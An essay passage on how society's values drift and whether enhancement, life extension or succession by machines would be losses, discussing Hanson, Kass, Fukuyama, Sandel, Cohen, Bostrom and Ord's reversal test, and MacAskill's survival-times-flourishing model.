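A society's values might change because people learned something, because somebody manipulated them, or without anyone intending it. The economist Robin Hanson worries about unintended change, which he calls *cultural drift*. He argues that for most of history there were thousands of fairly separate cultures. Those with harmful norms tended to shrink, starve or lose wars, while others copied the successful ones. Today much of the world shares one elite culture, so there are fewer alternatives to compare. Peace and wealth allow a society to survive its mistakes for a long time, and activists and fashions change norms quickly. Norms therefore keep changing, but very little removes the bad changes.

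His main example is the low fertility of rich countries, which he blames on norms about education, careers and parenting that few people chose with population in mind. Like Jones, he thinks groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually become the majority.

Hanson explains how values could drift, but he measures them by whether they help a culture survive and spread, which is not the same as whether they are good. When conquest and famine selected among cultures, for example, a norm that made a people better at conquest was adaptive. Many women who have one child and a career would still choose that after hearing Hanson's whole argument. It is also unclear how uniform the world's culture is, since people in the same city can disagree completely about religion and family.

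A different test is whether a person would keep a new value if she fully understood how she came to hold it. Someone who thinks sex before marriage is acceptable can learn that contraception helped cause this belief and still hold it, because a lower risk of unwanted pregnancy is a good reason to relax the rule. But if a stream of false claims had changed her mind, she would have reason to change it back. Values that result from drift can pass or fail this test, because people sometimes find good reasons for a norm that spread by accident.

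One weakness of the test is that the person reflecting already has the new values. If rulers conditioned people from birth to enjoy obedience, those people might approve of the conditioning even after learning about it. Asking the previous generation instead would give too much weight to the past, since slave-owners would have vetoed abolition. It also helps to ask whether people could still question the change, hear the case against it and reverse it. Freezing today's values to prevent drift would fail this additional test.

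In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warm versions made people more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. This belief could eventually affect what rights people think machines should have. It might be true, but the warm and cold versions were the same model with one adjustment to its manner, and a friendly manner is very poor evidence of consciousness. Participants who learned that the model's manner had influenced their belief would have good reason to discount that influence.

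## Which changes would be losses, and whether the present condition should be kept

Someone could accept that survival will probably bring great change and still want people to resist that change. Several philosophers argue that much longer lives, designed children or enhanced minds would mean losing something important, even if the technology worked perfectly. But they want to protect different things, and few of their arguments support keeping the present condition as a whole.

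### Mortality as a benefit

Leon Kass argues in First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay based on a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000, that people are better off because they die. He doesn't mean that any particular death is good, least of all a child's. He means that a life with a built-in limit is better than a life without one, and he gives four reasons:

- *Interest.* Pleasure does not grow in proportion to time. Kass doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games.
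- *Seriousness.* People pursue worthwhile things because time is short. Homer's gods have forever, and they live shallow, frivolous lives.
- *Beauty and love.* People may treasure flowers, and each other, because they know neither will last.
- *Virtue.* Only someone who can die can give her life for something. Odysseus turns down immortality with the nymph Calypso to go home to his mortal wife.

He concedes that the desire to understand, and the best friendships, might go on growing indefinitely. Those are big exceptions.

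Much of this is an argument against immortality, but people who stopped ageing would still be mortal. They could still risk their lives for others, and they would be risking centuries instead of decades, which might make courage nobler or just less common. But they could no longer foresee roughly when they would die. Kass quotes Montaigne, who found that illness gradually made him less attached to life. Without ageing, most deaths would be sudden and come to people in good health, and nobody could comfort a widow by saying that her husband's suffering was over. That would be a real loss, but it is a strange reason to keep ageing, because it values decline for making death easier to bear.

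Kass's argument about children is stronger. He thinks the wish for endless youth is hostile to children, since they come to take their parents' place. If life expectancy were 1,000 years and the population stayed at 8.3 billion, there would be only about 8 million births a year, and people under 18 would make up less than 2 percent of the population, compared with more than a quarter today. Most adults would rarely meet a child. A growing population could have more children, but only while it had room to grow.

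### Equal rights and designed children

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. If we set aside everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, beauty or intelligence, he thinks some essential quality remains that deserves respect. He calls this quality Factor X and identifies it with the way the typical human capacities combine, rather than with any single capacity such as reason or language. Biotechnology could give some people a different combination, and the basis for treating everyone as equals might then disappear.

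This is hard to sustain as a claim about what grounds rights. People already differ enormously in intelligence without differing in their basic rights, so it is unclear why making some of them more intelligent should change anyone's rights. But Fukuyama's political worry is serious. Aristocrats used to claim, wrongly, that they were naturally fitter to rule, and an enhanced class could make the same claim with better evidence. This worry is mainly a reason to oppose enhancement that only some people get, and it would be much weaker if everyone could have it.

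In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas fears that a child whose parents chose her genome would not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. She can argue with their ambitions for her and reject her upbringing, but she can't argue with the genome they chose. He would allow changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can safely presume that the child would agree to them.

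But nobody chooses their own genes, and some effects of upbringing, such as a native language, are also permanent. Habermas's objection must therefore be that another person deliberately fixed the child's traits. This is a strong objection to designing a child to be a violinist. It is weaker against giving a child a better memory, which would help her whatever she decided to do, and it does not apply to adults who alter themselves.

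### Human nature as a gift

In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), the philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He argues that parents should appreciate their children as gifts instead of trying to control how they turn out. He also argues that successful people who think of their talents as luck have a reason to share with the less lucky, and that this reason would weaken if parents chose those talents. He adds that people might blame the parents of a disabled child for failing to prevent the disability.

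Sandel doesn't think people should accept every misfortune as a gift, and he allows medicine to restore normal health. But ageing is both normal and the main cause of disease in rich countries, so it is unclear whether slowing it would count as healing or enhancement.

The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, makes a religious version of the argument in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The commission criticises transhumanism for trying to escape ageing and even death, and posthumanism for denying that there is any human form worth preserving. It holds that people receive their bodies and their dignity from God, and that their task is to make something of that gift within their relationships with others. It concludes that humanity needs a relationship with God that saves humanity without replacing it, rather than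 "an evolutionary leap beyond the present condition".

The International Theological Commission also treats dependence and vulnerability as integral parts of human life, and argues that disabled people's experience challenges the dream of escaping the body's limits. It warns that market forces could exclude poor people from any improvements. But it still allows for change. It tells readers not to resign themselves to all of life's limitations, and accepts that people can give new form to nature as long as they respect nature's laws.

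Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. Leo signed the encyclical exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*.

People who believe that life is a gift from God disagree about what follows from that belief. A Christian transhumanist essay, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, agrees with Leo that moral development has to keep pace with technology, but expresses hope that AI will be a step towards greater human flourishing. Kass recalls that a professor at a leading rabbinical seminary told him, when he asked about the medical pursuit of immortality, that Judaism would only welcome it.

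### Moderate and radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes only *radical* enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks the value people see in many activities depends on being able to imagine doing them. Spectators admire a great marathon runner partly because they know what running is like. A being that covered the distance in ten minutes would set a better time, but its run might mean no more to spectators than a car journey.

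Agar also warns against judging a change by how people would feel after it. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, the people taken over by aliens are content with their new condition, but viewers don't see that as a reason to join them.

Moderate steps add up, which is a difficulty for Agar. Over enough generations, embryo selection might take humanity past the posthuman threshold for intelligence, even though no parents would have done anything radical. Each generation would understand the next about as well as parents understand their children now. If that makes the change acceptable, Agar objects more to its speed than to its result.

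### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that we can value a thing for being the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it has. If a museum could get a slightly better painting by burning an old one, he would think it had a reason to refuse. He also argues, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given.

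Cohen admits that this attitude means giving up value. The blog post *Question of Conservatism* (2008) objects that he turns an understandable bias into a principle. Our unwillingness to swap our families for strangers we would get on with even better may only show that love distorts our preferences, in a way we should be glad of. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024), the reason to preserve things comes from people's attachments to them, which are painful to break.

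If the reason to keep today's way of life is that people are attached to it, that reason is strong for people who grew up with it and weaker for their great-grandchildren, who will be attached to something else. This supports slow change more than no change. If the reason is its history, it could last much longer.

Cohen's principle also favours life extension. Without it, nearly everyone alive now will die within about a century, and new people will take their places. Anyone who wants to keep particular valuable things, and thinks people are among them, has a reason to treat ageing.

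### If more and less both seem bad

The best-known argument against keeping things as they are is in Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep their combination, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their combination, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. It is unlikely that most customers in both groups already had the combination that suited them best.

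The *reversal test* is a way to detect this bias:

1. Take a proposal to change some trait that people think would have bad results overall, such as raising everyone's intelligence.
2. Ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, they must think the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Ask them why.
4. If they have no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

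The test relies on the fact that, for most levels of a trait, a slightly higher or lower level would be better. Suppose, crudely, that the best average lifespan is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 500 years. The chance that it lies within five years of today's average is then about 2 percent.

The US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, came close to applying the test to its own position in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The Council asked whether people already live too long, and said that it would not favour reducing the average lifespan but did not consider the present one ideal. It then dropped the subject, as Bostrom and Ord complain.

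Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to pass the test.

- *Evolution may have found the best level.* This is plausible for the size of the heart. It is less plausible for intelligence, since modern life demands far more reading and calculation than life on the savanna did, and food for a larger brain is now easy to get. Evolution also favours having descendants, not living well.
- *The transition may cost too much.* Americans might reasonably keep their old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. But the cost of rewriting school curricula for cleverer children would come once, while the benefits would last.
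- *The risks may be too great.* Unexpected results can also be good. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen music or medicine.
- *There may be no duty to create better-off people*, and a drastic enhancement might turn an existing person into someone else. Bostrom and Ord reply that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks that this is bad for them.

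Their reply about risk is the least convincing. If people can postpone an enhancement, they can still get most of its benefits later, but they can't undo a mistake that destroys civilization. The *Australopithecus* example shows that a species can give rise to something wonderful, but no *Australopithecus* is alive to enjoy the music, and someone who cared about the tribe itself might have voted against the change.

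The *double reversal test* is meant to answer the remaining objections. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Should they add new poison to the water to keep their intelligence at its current level? If that would be absurd, it must be good for them to become more intelligent, and then it would presumably have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

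Cohen's principle offers a conservative answer to the simple reversal test. If people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, a change in either direction could be bad without this being a coincidence. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) goes further and claims that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it, which would avoid relying on status quo bias. But the poison story is a problem for this answer when it is used to defend an average IQ of 100. Hardly anybody would poison the water to preserve that average, so people do not seem to value it the way they value a friend or an old city. Cohen's principle therefore gives a stronger reason to keep particular people, places and ways of life than to keep a trait at its current level.

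Both tests have limits. Bostrom and Ord admit that the simple test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level. They also accept that Sandel may pass it, since he seems to think parents should have less control over their children's traits than they have now. And they agree that adding four inches to everyone's height would probably not be worth replacing all the clothes and doorways.

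### Successors that are not human

Replacement by non-human successors is the hardest case for both sides. In one version, people gradually stop having children, live long and comfortable lives, and leave the world to machines wiser and happier than they were. Nobody is killed or deceived. The machines would count as a continuation of humanity under Bostrom's broad definition.

Someone who adds up welfare should approve of the replacement, provided that the machines are conscious. If there is a 50 percent chance that they are, their future would have to be twice as good as the human one to match it in expected value. Cohen would see a loss whether or not they are conscious, because something valuable would be gone and its replacement would not bring it back. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody would struggle to identify anyone who was harmed, except perhaps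 people who had wanted grandchildren.

Kass praises mortality because it lets one generation make way for the next, and he describes children as bearers of their parents' hopes, truths and traditions. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that title. If machines learned from human books and cared about what people had cared about, they would carry on some of what Kass wants parents to pass on, which complicates his position. Kass could reply that raising a child means sharing a body, a home and a common fate with her, and that training a machine is nothing like it.

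But replacement is hard to justify even for people enthusiastic about machines. Machines could exist alongside humans, perhaps on other planets where humans would struggle to live. That would bring most of the benefits without losing everything if the machines turned out not to be conscious, and Cohen would have much less to object to. Anyone arguing for complete replacement has to claim that humans would take up resources that machines could use better. By that reasoning, less happy people ought to be replaced by happier ones, which very few moral theories allow in practice.

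### Five tests for a loss

The arguments so far suggest several tests for whether a change is a loss. People could ask whether the human species continues, whether existing individuals survive, whether everyone affected agreed, whether present values persist, or whether anyone could undo the change. The table applies each test to five changes.

| Is it a loss? | Biological continuity | Personal survival | Consent | Preserved values | Reversibility |
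|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choose to stop ageing | No | No | No | Perhaps, over time | No, if they can stop treatment |
| Parents select for intelligence over many generations | Perhaps eventually | No | Yes, the children can't agree | Perhaps | Partly |
| People upload their minds and their bodies die | Yes | Disputed | No, if voluntary | No, if the copies are accurate | Yes |
| Rulers condition everyone from birth to enjoy obedience | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody will want to undo it |
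| Conscious machines peacefully succeed humans | Yes | No | No, if everyone agreed | Depends on the machines | Yes |

Biological continuity is the weakest test, because the conditioned society passes it and almost everyone would consider that society a terrible loss. Personal survival matters a great deal to the people concerned, but testing for it would miss a loss that happens between one generation and the next. Consent protects adults well, but nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Preserving present values would be a good test only if all of them were good.

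Kass argues that humanity couldn't try out the conquest of death and then decide whether it had been an improvement. Physically it could, because anyone could stop the treatment and start to age. But First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009), which sympathises with Kass, doubts that people would ever choose a death they could avoid. Even so, a society that stayed in the new condition because its members preferred it would be very different from one that couldn't go back however much they regretted it.

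The most useful tests of where caution is needed are whether people consent to a change and whether it can be reversed, although failing either test does not prove that the new condition would be worse. Life extension for adults who want it passes both tests, while permanent conditioning fails both. Universal replacement by machines would pass the consent test only if everyone agreed to it.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

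So far the comparison has been with the present. A future could be better than the present and still waste most of its potential. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, proposes a simple model of this:

value of the future = survival × flourishing

*Survival* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would leave the future with roughly no value. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the best feasible future. MacAskill gives an example with 80 percent survival and 10 percent flourishing, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best feasible future.

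Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do the same, since 80 percent of 12.5 is also 10. Perfect flourishing would raise the value to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points instead of 2, or 36 times as much. In general, with S for survival and F for flourishing,

gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival = S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

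The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last two assume that surviving futures are better than he thinks.

| Survival | Flourishing | Flourishing that would match certain survival | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 62.5% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | impossible | 0.4 |

The argument therefore depends on flourishing being low. MacAskill thinks people picturing a utopia would describe something like today's society without its worst faults, and that this might be only slightly better than the present when compared with the best feasible future. On his scale, keeping the present condition forever would give up nearly all the value the future could have. But someone who thinks a just, healthy and happy Earth is already most of what one could reasonably want would choose the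 last row, where survival matters more.

Very different sets of futures can also have the same average. If flourishing is 10 percent, every surviving future could be mildly good, or 60 percent of them could be half as good as possible and the other 40 percent as bad as the first group is good. In the second case, the priority would be to prevent the bad futures. MacAskill counts avoiding terrible futures as work on flourishing, but his series concentrates on making good futures better.

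MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving flourishing as the strongest argument against his approach. By his figures, an eighth of a percentage point of flourishing is worth as much as a whole point of survival, but this doesn't help if nobody knows how to achieve it. Work on survival can be more concrete, since researchers can test a vaccine, for example. Future people might also improve a mediocre world without our help, but extinction is irreversible. MacAskill expects they probably won't come close to the best futures by default, and thinks people today could have a lasting effect. He concludes only that flourishing and survival are about equally important to work on.

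The model also leaves out the harm to the eight billion people extinction would kill. Their deaths would be a disaster even if the long-run future were worth very little. MacAskill accepts that obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

### Postponing the answer

If nobody knows what the best future is, it may be wise to put off choosing one. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, and then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. People would live ordinary lives in the meantime, and only some of them would work on the question.

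This would let Kass and Bostrom continue their argument without settling it now. To be fair to both, it would have to allow reversible changes and postpone only the irreversible ones. At today's death rate, about 6 billion people would die during a century of reflection. If treatments for ageing were available, withholding them would settle the question in Kass's favour for everyone who died.

Even then, somebody would have to stop impatient groups from going ahead. Robin Hanson has objected that this would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. The people reflecting would also change over time, so their conclusion after 500 years might owe more to cultural drift than to good arguments.

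MacAskill prefers to aim for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Unlike the long reflection, viatopia needn't be a pause, and people could experiment while they argued.

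Viatopia is still not neutral. A community that believes God has already revealed how people should live may see no value in keeping many futures open. Some people's choices will also close off others' options. If one group started filling the galaxy with copies of itself, everybody else would have fewer places to go. Viatopia would need rules about such choices, and people who disagree about the good life would have to agree on those rules.

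### Communities that opt out

A simpler solution is to let everyone decide for themselves. Some communities might refuse life extension and genetic selection, as the Amish refuse many modern technologies. This would suit Cohen, whose main concern is that valuable things continue to exist. It would not satisfy Fukuyama, who fears a world divided between enhanced and ordinary people. It would not satisfy Habermas either, because other parents would still be designing their children.

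Such communities also probably couldn't stay as they are. The Amish depend on the society around them. American courts let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and they sell goods to outsiders and use ordinary hospitals. Many have left farming for workshops and construction, partly because land became too expensive. In a much richer world, neighbours could outbid a community that had opted out for nearly everything it didn't already own. And if dangerous inventions made close surveillance necessary, the community would probably have to accept it too, because someone could hide a laboratory there.

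Children raise a harder problem. Courts already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. If most people lived for centuries, a court might take much the same view of parents whose refusal of treatment would leave a child to die at eighty. If the treatment also worked on adults, the community could let its children choose at 18, but some would leave. If 15 percent of each generation left and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, only about a fifth of the community would remain after ten generations. Larger families could make up the loss, as they do among the Amish.

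Those who stayed would also differ from people today in an important way, even if they farmed the same fields, married at the same age and died at eighty, because they would know that they could have lived much longer. Kass values mortality partly because people have to accept it as a limit. In an opted-out community, each member would have to keep choosing it, even when she was ill and a cure was available in the next town.
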